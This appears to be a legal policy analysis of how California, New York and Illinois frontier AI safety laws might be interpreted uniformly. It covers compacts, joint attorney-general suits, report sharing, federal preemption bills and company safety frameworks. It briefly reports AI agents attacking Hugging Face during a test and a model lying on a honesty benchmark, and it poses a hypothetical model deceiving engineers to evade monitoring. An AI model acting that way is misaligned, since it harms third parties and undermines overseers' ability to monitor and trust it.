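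Each of the commission's standards has "the force and effect of law" in those states unless a state opts out of it. More than 40 states have joined, including Illinois, but California and New York have not. Large states gain less from sharing the work because they have enough staff to review policies themselves, and insurers will accept a separate filing to reach their customers.

*Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), a Colorado Supreme Court case about one life insurance policy, exposed a legal problem with this design. In January 2014, Amica issued a $500,000 policy that excluded suicide for the first two years, as the commission's standard allowed. A Colorado statute let insurers exclude it for only one year. The insured man died by suicide in March 2015, between the two limits, and Amica refused to pay the beneficiary, Michael Wertz.

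The court sided with Wertz. Colorado's legislature can let an agency fill in the details of a law, but it can't delegate the power to override a statute, and the court saw no reason to treat an interstate agency differently from a Colorado one. Amica pointed out that the legislature could have opted out of the standard, but the court replied that an opt-out would apply only to the future, so the invalid standard would still have governed in the meantime. Colorado's insurance commissioner had a vote on the joint commission, but a commissioner can't repeal a statute.

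The decision left joint agencies one way to override state statutes, which is for Congress to approve their compact and so turn it into federal law. Congress had approved the compacts in all the earlier cases where agencies had done this. The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement* argues that Congress had implicitly approved the commission's compact too, a position the commission had never taken before it lost. In 2006 Congress authorised the District of Columbia to join an insurance compact and to delegate "the requisite power and authority" to a joint commission. This is some evidence that Congress knew of the compact and did not object. But the 2006 law gives permission to the District, whose powers come from Congress anyway, and a court could easily decide that it does not affect Colorado's constitution.

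### Whether states could create a binding AI commission

The US Constitution forbids states from making any "Agreement or Compact" with one another without the consent of Congress, but the Supreme Court has never applied this literally. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), companies facing the Commission's audits argued that the tax compact was void because Congress had not approved it. The Court upheld the compact because it did not increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. The Court reasoned that the members could do nothing together that they couldn't do separately, could reject the Commission's rules, and could leave at any time.

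The features that kept the tax compact from being struck down in 1978 are largely the same ones that made it unenforceable in *Gillette*, so states that want a stronger body take on more legal risk. The insurance compact's drafters thought they didn't need Congress's consent because a 1945 federal law leaves insurance regulation to the states, but Congress has passed no such law for AI.

Under *Wertz*, an AI commission could still do some useful work. A joint standard that defined "material modification" would fill in a detail without contradicting a statute. Colorado's court accepts that kind of delegation if the legislature sets limits on it. A joint 48-hour deadline for incident reports would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because California's statute allows 15 days. The courts of California, New York and Illinois would each apply their own state's constitution, and they could disagree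 about whether the commission was valid.

### The privacy regulators' consortium

Regulators can also cooperate without a compact. In April 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined later that year. The members meet regularly, share expertise and coordinate investigations under a memorandum of understanding. Their states' privacy laws are similar but not identical, which makes the consortium the closest existing parallel for the frontier AI laws.

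In September 2025, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint sweep. They wrote to companies that appeared to be ignoring Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends every website a user visits a request not to sell the user's data. A company that received the letters would have struggled to argue that it had to honor the request in one of those states but not in another.

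But the sweep enforced an interpretation that the states shared before the consortium existed. California's regulations already required businesses to honour opt-out signals, and Colorado had put one such signal, Global Privacy Control, on an official list. The consortium has not yet shown that it can settle a disagreement among its members about what a rule means. The sweep also enforced a rule that engineers can test in seconds by switching on the setting and watching what a website does, and nobody can test "adequacy of mitigations" that way.

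### Joint action by attorneys general

State attorneys general have long worked together without a joint agency. A few offices usually lead the investigation of a company, and the group agrees to share documents without giving up legal privileges. If the company settles, it negotiates one set of terms with the whole group. Each state then normally files the settlement in its own court, under its own consumer protection law, and a judge approves it without deciding whether the company broke that law.

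Such settlements spread common security requirements after the Target and Marriott data breaches, and they can also spread an interpretation of the law. In 2022 Google paid $391.5 million to 40 states over its location settings. Users who switched off "Location History" often didn't realise that a second setting, "Web & App Activity", could still record where they were. The states considered this deceptive, and Google agreed to explain its settings more clearly. Lawyers for other app makers could see that a privacy switch should do what an ordinary user expects.

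Uniform settlements have two drawbacks as a source of law. First, states can stay out, as Arizona and California did in the Google case, settling separately for $85 million and $93 million. Second, the terms reflect what the company was willing to accept. A developer might agree that cutting its outside testing teams from three to one is a "material modification" because a 30-day notice is little burden, even if its lawyers think a court would have disagreed. Other developers would then face an interpretation that nobody had contested.

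OpenAI was already facing a joint investigation before the attack on Hugging Face. On June 12, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James served it with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). The subpoena covered a wide range of topics, and OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). After the attack, a coalition of attorneys general told the company in a letter that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The coalition did not need a frontier AI law to make that claim, so states without one could join on equal terms.

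### Eight nearly identical complaints

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers, and that the complaints share long identical passages. But each state filed separately, in its own courts.

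The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They describe ChatGPT encouraging delusions, failing to discourage suicide and giving dangerous medical advice, and they accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Many of the claims resemble ones that states brought against Meta, which settled in August, so lawyers are applying a theory from that case to OpenAI.

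The complaints also cover "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. Only Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. A ruling on that count would be one of the first to address how carefully a developer must run such tests, and it would come from a state with no frontier AI law.

Sharing lawyers keeps the states' arguments consistent, but judges can still rule differently. Counting Florida's June suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. California can combine related cases from its own courts, and most of the private suits against OpenAI there are now in one proceeding, but no procedure combines cases from the courts of different states. One judge could hold that "safe" is a vague boast that no reasonable parent would rely on, while another holds that it is a factual claim OpenAI must be able to support.

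A joint settlement is the most likely way to resolve the nine cases uniformly. The shared lawyers make that easier because OpenAI can negotiate with one team. California, New York and Illinois did not join these suits, and Bonta sued separately a month later, so a settlement might set one standard for safety claims in nine states while California's courts develop another.

### Sharing safety reports between states

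The three AI offices will each collect information that the others could use. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened its own portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register there by January 1. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sharing what New York learns with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

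State financial regulators share a licensing platform, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System. Mortgage lenders, money transmitters and other financial companies use it to apply for licences in many states at once. It belongs to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents financial regulators from all 50 states. New York's AI office is inside the Department of Financial Services, which already uses the system, so the office would not have to build a new one or persuade other states' financial regulators to sign up.

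The legal basis is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The office may send two kinds of document to "other governmental entities":

- Reports of critical safety incidents, which give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.
- Summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which normally arrive every three months.

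The office can weigh the severity of an incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies. It may also consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before it sends anything.

California's power to share reports with New York in return is less certain. Its statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets officials send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". In a California statute, "state agencies" usually means California's own. A court could read the phrase to include New York's office, but a cautious official might not risk it, and information would then go only from New York to California. California also tells its officials to "strongly consider" the risks of sharing, while New York leaves this to its officials' discretion.

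Confidentiality is the harder problem. New York exempts the reports it shares with other states from its own public records law, but it can't exempt them from another state's. California's exemption covers incident reports submitted to its Office of Emergency Services under the TFAIA, and a copy sent by New York would not have been submitted that way. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might cover part of the copy. In a state with no frontier AI law, a journalist's public records request for the reports could succeed.

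A federal statute gives information in the licensing system some protection. The information keeps its confidential status under state law, and officials who oversee mortgages or financial services can share it. New York's Department of Financial Services qualifies, but California's Office of Emergency Services and Illinois's emergency agency, which most need the reports, do not. New York could send them copies directly under section 1422, but those copies would lose the federal protection. A written promise of confidentiality from each recipient would help, though it couldn't override a records statute.

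### Whether shared information leads to shared readings

Officials would learn from incident reports how developers interpret the law, as well as about safety, because a developer has to explain why it thinks an incident qualifies. If a company reports a deceptive model to New York but not to California, California's officials could ask why the same wording required a report in only one state. Most companies would probably avoid that question by reporting to both.

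Sharing incident reports would also let other states benefit from New York's shorter deadline. A developer that learns of an incident on March 1 must tell New York by March 4 but may have until March 16 to tell California. If New York's office passes the report on at once, California learns of the incident up to twelve days before the developer has to report it there.

However, a company files a report only when it has decided that an incident qualifies, so the borderline cases, where states are most likely to disagree, may never be reported. If OpenAI had taken the same view as California, officials would have learned nothing from the reports about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

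The tax commission's experience suggests another limit, which is that better information helps most when officials differ because they don't know what the others have done. The commission's members shared audits, model regulations and a permanent staff, but their courts still disagreed about "business income" for decades, even though they could read one another's opinions.

New York's section 1422 permits the office to share reports but does not require it to consult the other states about what the law means. The three AI offices could agree to consult each other through a nonbinding memorandum like the privacy consortium's, which would not need a compact. The most useful term would be a promise to circulate draft guidance before publishing it. New York's office would then hear California's objections to a definition of "material modification" while it could still change the draft. The attorneys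 general would also need to take part, since the Illinois attorney general could otherwise sue over a change that all three offices had agreed was routine.

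## Appellate review, certified questions and federal standards

If the Illinois attorney general sued over a framework change that all three AI offices considered routine, judges would have to decide whether the change was material. Appeals could settle that question only for Illinois, because the highest courts of California and New York have the final say on their own states' statutes. A single national answer would have to come from federal courts or federal law, and neither is certain to provide one.

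### Appeals within one state

Courts within a single state can take years to agree on what a law means. California's Court of Appeal has six districts. If the district in San Francisco ruled that cutting outside testing teams from three to one is a "material modification", and the district in Los Angeles ruled that it isn't, a trial judge in San Diego could follow either. In New York and Illinois, trial judges follow the appeals court for their own part of the state when those courts disagree, so a developer could face one rule in Manhattan and another in Buffalo. A state's highest court can resolve the conflict, and California's court rules list uniformity among the reasons for taking a case.

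Attorneys general will probably bring too few framework cases for such conflicts to arise soon. More likely, a single appellate ruling will stand for years because nobody litigates the question again.

### Questions that federal courts send to state courts

Federal courts will hear some disputes under the state AI laws, but usually not the states' penalty suits. A federal court can take a case under state law if the parties are citizens of different states, and a state doesn't count as a citizen of any state. But suppose a San Francisco developer fires a safety engineer who warned that a model could help people make a biological weapon. She moves to Nevada and sues under California's whistleblower section for more than $75,000. A federal court can take that case, and it may have to decide how probable a disaster must be to count as a "catastrophic risk".

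If California's courts haven't answered the question, the federal judge has to predict what the state's Supreme Court would say. A wrong prediction can last a long time. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, interpreted section 16600, the statute behind *Whyte*, to allow contracts that barred a person from only a small part of their field. Until the California Supreme Court rejected that view 21 years later in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the same contract could be valid in federal court and void in state court.

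A federal court can avoid guessing by certifying the question, which means asking the state's highest court for the answer. In the engineer's case, certification would work like this:

1. The Ninth Circuit concludes that no California precedent controls the question and that the answer could decide the appeal.
2. It pauses the appeal and sends California's Supreme Court the question with a statement of the facts.
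3. The state court decides whether to accept. It can decline, in which case the Ninth Circuit must predict after all, or it can reword the question.
4. Both sides file briefs and argue. Other developers, or New York's attorney general, can ask to file briefs too.
5. The state court publishes its answer, which binds California's courts, and the Ninth Circuit applies it to the engineer's case.

*Hamilton v. Beretta*, the New York ruling in favour of gun makers, answered a certified question from a federal court. A federal jury in Brooklyn had found several manufacturers negligent in 1999. The federal appeals court sent its question to New York's highest court in August 2000 and received an answer only eight months later, in April 2001.

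Each state decides which courts may send it certified questions. California and New York accept them from any federal appeals court and from other states' highest courts. Illinois accepts them only from the US Supreme Court and the Seventh Circuit, so a federal appeals court in San Francisco or New York with a question about Illinois's audit rules would have to predict how the Illinois Supreme Court would answer.

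The California and New York certification rules do not let New York's Court of Appeals ask California what "material modification" means in a RAISE Act suit. A court can certify a question only if the other state's law could decide the case, and a RAISE Act suit depends on New York law. Two federal appeals courts could send the same question to the two states, but the answers could still be opposite. When Hawaii's Supreme Court answered a certified question about the trade secrets act in *BlueEarth*, it clarified Hawaii's law but left Wisconsin's contrary rule in place.

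### How much a shared supreme court can do

The Supreme Court would have final authority over how other courts interpret a federal AI statute, but it hears few cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Courts of Appeals*, the Court decided 69 argued cases in its 2023 term, while the federal appeals courts issue thousands of precedential decisions a year.

Twelve of those appeals courts each cover a region, or circuit, and a ruling by one doesn't bind the others. In *Twelve Sisters*, Shauku (2018) examined 151 conflicts between circuits that were active between 1998 and 2010: 64 in employment discrimination, 39 in labour law, 27 in search and seizure and 21 in securities law. Shauku found them through a monthly legal news report, used a legal database to trace the courts involved, and counted only conflicts that judges themselves had described.

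By the end of 2015, only 46 of the 151 conflicts had ended. The Supreme Court resolved 39, the circuits came to agree on six, and Congress fixed one by amending a statute. The other 105 had lasted 20 years on average. In the oldest, which dated from 1962, the Ninth Circuit disagreed with seven others about whether courts may look beyond the text of a union contract.

Some judges and scholars defend these conflicts as a way of learning. In their view, several courts try different answers, the arguments improve, and the Supreme Court eventually picks the best rule. Shauku tested whether the record supports this view.

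| If conflict helped courts learn | What happened |
|---|---|
| Most conflicts would end | 30% did |
| Most resolutions would come after two to six years, long enough to learn but not to neglect | 6 of 46 did |
| Three to seven circuits would have ruled first | True of 31 of the 46 |
| The circuit that started the conflict would usually prove right | 52% of the time |
| The majority of circuits would usually prove right | 48% of the time |

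Shauku concludes that there is little evidence of learning. I'd separate two claims here.

 

Conflicts do last, but probably not as long as the finding suggests. A conflict that ran for 30 years was much more likely to be active between 1998 and 2010 than one that ran for six months, so long conflicts are overrepresented in the sample. An older study by Arthur Hellman, which Shauku summarises, followed 201 conflicts that had reached the Supreme Court around 1990. By the late 1990s, courts and legislators had ended 62 of them, another 63 had faded away, and Hellman thought at most 50 were still doing real harm.

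The finding about learning is weaker. The Supreme Court tends to take close questions, so one would expect success rates of roughly 50 percent whether or not the justices learn. Justices who learned from a well-argued minority view would also fail the majority test.

Agreement among the circuits doesn't prove that they are right, either. In *Kyllo*, the Ninth Circuit changed its mind in 1999 and joined four other circuits in holding that police do not conduct a search when they point a thermal camera at a house. The Supreme Court then rejected that view.

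State courts also interpret federal statutes, and may favour their own governments when they do. Joondeph (2003), in *Exploring the “Myth of Parity” in State Taxation*, looked for such bias in rulings on Public Law 86-272. This 1959 federal statute stops a state from taxing the income of an out-of-state company that does little more there than solicit orders for goods. Companies generally have to bring these disputes in state court, and only the US Supreme Court can review the result.

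Joondeph found 56 reported state decisions and grouped them by which ruling would bring the court's own state more tax. In 46, the court was deciding whether its own state could tax a company, so a yes would increase that state's revenue. In the other ten, it was deciding whether a different state could tax the company, and a yes would reduce its own state's revenue. For example, a drug company with a warehouse in Oregon argued that its sales staff did enough in Washington to make it taxable there, because Oregon could then tax a smaller share of its income.

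| Whose power to tax was in dispute | Decisions | Court found the power to tax |
|---|---|---|
| The court's own state | 46 | 30 (65%) |
| Another state | 10 | 6 (60%) |

The rates are nearly equal, whereas a biased court would have said yes much more often in the first group than in the second. But one different ruling in the second group would have moved its rate by ten points, and companies that expected bias may have sued only when their case was strong. The study also tested for favouritism, not disagreement, so the averages could have matched even if Oregon's judges had read the statute broadly and Missouri's had read it narrowly.

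The Supreme Court didn't define "solicitation of orders" until *Wisconsin v. Wrigley* (1992), 33 years after Congress passed the statute. It reversed Wisconsin's highest court, which had ruled for Wrigley and against the state's tax department.

Congress could therefore reduce disagreement over a federal AI statute more reliably by letting an agency write binding national rules, or by sending every appeal to one court, as it did for patents in 1982, than by relying on the Supreme Court to resolve it.

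### Consumer laws that follow federal decisions

States can borrow federal interpretations without waiting for Congress. Illinois's consumer fraud act requires judges to consider how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal courts interpret the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Many other states have similar requirements.

States that borrow federal standards can end up with different ones, because federal law changes and states borrow it at different times. In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court adopted a test of unfairness that the FTC had set out in 1964. Courts applying it consider whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral or oppressive, and whether it substantially injures consumers. By then the FTC had already moved to a narrower test, which Congress wrote into the federal statute in 1994. Under that test, a practice is unfair only if it causes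 substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. New York used the newer test when it gave its attorney general power over unfair practices. California's appeals courts disagree about whether to use it in consumer cases.

Illinois and New York took their legal tests from the same federal agency, but they could have to argue the same case differently. If a developer left an AI test unattended and its agents ran up a stranger's $30,000 cloud bill, Illinois could argue that breaking a published safety promise offends public policy, while New York would have to show substantial injury and weigh it against the benefits of the testing.

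### Federal money and the family support act

Congress can also make federal funding conditional on states enacting matching text. Before the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act, several states could issue support orders for the same child, so a father might owe $300 a month under one and $500 under another. Under the act, only one order controls. In 1996 Congress required states to enact it by 1998 or lose federal money for their child support programs, and every state enacted it.

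Congress used the same method in 2014 for an updated version. In April 2015 an Idaho House committee rejected the update by one vote, partly because some members feared that Idaho would have to enforce foreign religious rulings. With tens of millions of dollars at stake, the legislature passed it in a special session in May.

Federal money removed the worry that other states wouldn't follow, which defeated the revision of the sales article. It would be harder to use for frontier AI because states don't depend on federal grants to run their AI offices, so Congress would have to attach the condition to other money. The Supreme Court requires such conditions to relate to the purpose of the funding, and in 2012 it ruled that threatening a state's existing Medicaid money was coercive.

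### When a federal standard counts as compliance

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that each of the three AI laws lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. California's provision covers incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that instead of the state's reporting requirements. A developer that makes this declaration and fails to meet the federal standard violates California's law.

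If all three states designated the same federal standard, developers could follow one reporting rule. But each state decides separately, comparing the federal standard with its own requirements. A seven-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days and looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires that the federal standard mandate outside audits at least as rigorous as its own.

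| Hypothetical federal standard | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports within 7 days, no audits | Could accept | Probably couldn't | Couldn't |
| Reports within 48 hours, no audits | Could accept | Could accept | Couldn't |
| Reports within 48 hours, equally rigorous audits | Could accept | Could accept | Could accept |

In the first case, a developer might use the federal definition of an incident in California and the shared state definition in the other two states. The three states now define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words, but they would then be applying different definitions. Even in the last case, one agency might act a year before another, or decide that the federal definition is too narrow to be equivalent.

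Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These audits could bring a federal standard closer to meeting Illinois's condition, but Illinois would still have to judge whether they are as rigorous as its own.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

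No federal statute governs frontier AI safety, and for most of the past year the federal government mainly tried to stop the state laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", according to CSIS. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt such laws. The order can't displace a state statute by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. Two Democratic senators have proposed blocking the order, according to Sen. Chris Murphy's office (*Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump’s State AI Law Moratorium*).

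Congress moved toward preemption and then away from it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the clause, which covered any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" but not laws on what happens after a company deploys a model.

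The three state laws have requirements on both sides of that line. Developers must provide a transparency report when they release a model, but much of a developer's framework concerns testing and internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the draft might have stopped a state from requiring a report about the attack.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced the revised bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. By contrast, a September Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

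By early December there were three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and Hashim and colleagues note that none would preempt stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organizations verify developers' safety; no binding federal safety standards |
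| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organizations check it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies; binding standards; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on the pace of development |

None of the three bills is law, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

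### A federal minimum or full preemption

The December proposals would set a federal minimum that every developer must meet and any state may exceed. This would make the weakest rules more alike. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would hardly matter, because companies would have to tell the federal government sooner. A federal minimum would do much less to give the wording the three states share a single meaning. New York could still demand a framework "in detail", Illinois could require its own audit, and each state's courts could define "material modification" for themselves. If Congress used similar wording, state judges could cite the federal interpretation, but they wouldn't have to follow it.

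Full preemption would replace the state laws with one federal text, but how much uniformity that brings depends on which laws the preemption clause covers. The June draft covered only laws that specifically regulate model development. California's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute apply to business in general, so Bonta's suit against OpenAI could probably have gone ahead under that draft. Such a clause would remove the most similar state laws while leaving the most varied ones in force.

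A broader preemption clause could also displace consumer and negligence law, but then people injured by a model might be unable to sue unless Congress gave them a new claim. Courts would have to decide how far the clause reached. Congress restricted state rules on cigarette warnings in the 1960s, but the Supreme Court didn't decide which smokers' lawsuits survived until *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), when the justices split three ways.

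The case for preemption is that a model released online reaches every state at once, so having fifty answers to one safety question makes little sense. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors said in a July statement carried by Capitol Releases that a uniform standard would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". A single standard would also stop one large state from setting policy for people who can't vote there.

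Opponents doubt that the federal standard would be any good, or that Congress would keep it up to date. Public Citizen (2026) argued in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the June draft would have left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but still thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

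CSIS takes a position between these, treating the states as test beds whose results Congress should use. It observes that the strictest state proposals failed while moderate ones became law. Its argument is as much about when Congress should preempt state laws as about whether it should, because Congress can learn from the states only while they are free to differ.

The opponents' worry about updating seems to me the strongest point on either side.

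Safety practice is changing yearly, but the Supreme Court did not decide what Congress's 1959 tax statute meant until 1992. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California's panel proposed a 48-hour reporting deadline. Under full preemption, no state could have adopted it, and every state would have had to wait for the same federal amendment. The June draft's three-year limit would have eased this only in part, because the three state laws would presumably have come back into force with their 2025 and 2026 wording.

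## One company safety framework for every state

A frontier developer has to decide how to test its models, what to publish and when to report an incident before courts or Congress settle what the state laws mean. Where two states interpret a duty differently, it can comply with both by following the strictest interpretation a court might plausibly adopt, so its practices can stay the same in every state.

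A company is most likely to use one safety framework for every state when it can't easily divide its conduct by state. Anu Bradford, a law professor who studies how EU rules spread to other countries, calls this non-divisibility. A developer trains a model once, tests it once and publishes its framework on one website. It could file incident reports state by state, but separate practices save little when so few companies and agencies are involved. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only twelve developers that have published such policies.

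### The frameworks that companies have published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and said it would use the framework to meet that law "and other regulatory requirements". The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

OpenAI (2026) made a similar split in May. It kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework and added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal duties. The new document names the TFAIA and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying with the TFAIA and another with the EU code.

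Google has a single policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI notes that Google doesn't appear to have written a separate compliance document, and tentatively welcomes this.

None of the three companies appears to have announced a separate version of its safety framework for New York or Illinois, although Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal duties from their voluntary policies.

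When a company uses one document to comply with several laws, a promise it makes to follow one law can become enforceable under another. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, a commitment that follows the EU code. But OpenAI declares that the whole document is its framework under the TFAIA. If it missed a review, California's attorney general could argue that it had broken state law. OpenAI would probably answer that the TFAIA covers only the parts about catastrophic risk.

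New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail", which applies from January 1, 2027, will be an early test of the single framework. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, read the New York law as demanding more detail than California's. In its document, OpenAI promises only that it "may" consult outside experts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. If New York's office objects to such gaps, a company could add an appendix for New York alone, or rewrite its framework for everyone and so spread New York's reading to other states.

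### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, June 7, 2027, engineers find logs showing that a model in ordinary use deceived them to get around monitoring. Their company's lawyers immediately conclude that the facts support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California's 15-day deadline falls on June 22 or later. The company writes one report and sends it to all three states on Wednesday.

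By reporting early, the company also avoids any dispute over when it "discovered" the incident and California's 15 days began.

The same approach works for "material modification". If a company cuts its outside testing teams from three to one, and only New York considers the change material, the company can satisfy New York by posting a justification online, which does no harm in other states.

Companies don't have to work this way. OpenAI has one response plan for all AI safety incidents but promises to report "within the required deadlines", which leaves it free to use California's extra days. It might want the extra time because an account written in the first 72 hours could be wrong. The strictest deadline may also come from outside the United States. Kodama and Chen list an EU deadline of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity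 breach such as the theft of model weights.

### Where the strictest reading doesn't help

Sometimes no state's reading of the law is stricter in every respect. A biology test score that a developer redacts from its framework might be a trade secret in California but not in New York. If a New York judge orders the developer to publish the score, it will no longer be secret in California either. Publishing it from the start would avoid a penalty for redacting it but give up the secret. If the score helped attackers find a weak safeguard, publishing it could also make the model less safe.

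A company's duties in different states could also conflict outright. For example, a California judge might seal a safety assessment that the state had obtained in a lawsuit, while Illinois required the company to publish an audit describing the same assessment. The company would then have to ask a judge or agency for relief. Nothing in the three statutes obviously creates such a conflict, so it would more likely come from a court order or settlement.

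Penalties add up across states even when the states agree. In the earlier example of a test left unattended for 14 days, the maximum penalties total $3 million if each state counts one violation, and $94 million if each counts every day as a separate violation. A company with one framework breaks the same promise in all three states at once, and because the laws match, each attorney general can use the same evidence.

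The hardest problem is a sentence in the framework that only one state considers misleading. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over such a sentence. xAI's framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

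No state frontier AI law was in force then. If the same thing happened in 2028, a California judge might accept the explanation, and a New York judge might find the threshold misleading because it mentioned no exception. The company would have to correct the sentence for readers in every state, because they all use the same website, and it could still owe New York a penalty for the original wording. Following the strictest reading protects a company only if its lawyers anticipated that reading.

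The company could also respond by replacing the threshold with a vaguer promise. One state's strict reading of a voluntary promise may therefore lead to weaker promises in every state, whereas a strict reading of a deadline leads to faster reports in all of them.

### Data breach notices

Companies have dealt with similar but not identical state laws on data breaches for more than twenty years. California's law, in force since 2003, requires businesses to tell people when an unauthorized person has acquired certain personal data about them. By 2018 every state had a breach notification law, and Congress still hasn't passed a general one.

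California's law did not immediately become the national rule. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers, notified about 35,000 Californians. It agreed to notify roughly 110,000 people elsewhere only after a public outcry and pressure from other states' attorneys general. ChoicePoint could begin with the legal minimum because it is easy to send letters to residents of only one state.

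Companies can now meet many of the differences with one practice, but not all of them.

| Difference between state laws | Example | Can one practice satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for telling people | Florida allows 30 days, Texas 60 | Yes, by notifying everyone within 30 days |
| Exception for low-risk breaches | Florida has one, California doesn't | Yes, by notifying everyone |
| Content of the letter | California requires a general description of the breach; Massachusetts forbids describing its nature | No, the company needs two letters |
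| Notice to officials | States use different forms and thresholds | Not fully, because the company must file separately |

Law firms keep charts of the state rules. After a breach, a company typically sorts the affected people by state and sends a standard letter with variations for different states.

The cost of these differences is uncertain. IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach* report put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million, including about $390,000, or 9 percent, for notification. Notification includes sending letters, working out the legal requirements and dealing with regulators, so differences between laws can explain only part of that expense. But the average covers many countries, and American breaches cost more than twice as much overall. The report doesn't estimate how much a company would save if one law replaced fifty.

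Reading three statutes and filing three forms probably costs a frontier AI company a trivial amount compared with $500 million in revenue. Changing how it tests or releases its models could cost far more, and the breach figures are of little use in estimating that cost.

### "Reverse federalism" and the patchwork

OpenAI wants states to deliberately match their laws. In March 2025, it asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). As federal legislation stalled, the company lobbied large states to pass similar laws, a strategy its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism".

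In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that states can build a de facto national standard "by passing laws that mirror one another". He identifies three core elements: incident reporting, independent audits, and a safety framework with published risk assessments. He warns that adding much more risks "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would divert money from safety, especially at small companies. He also wants states to leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

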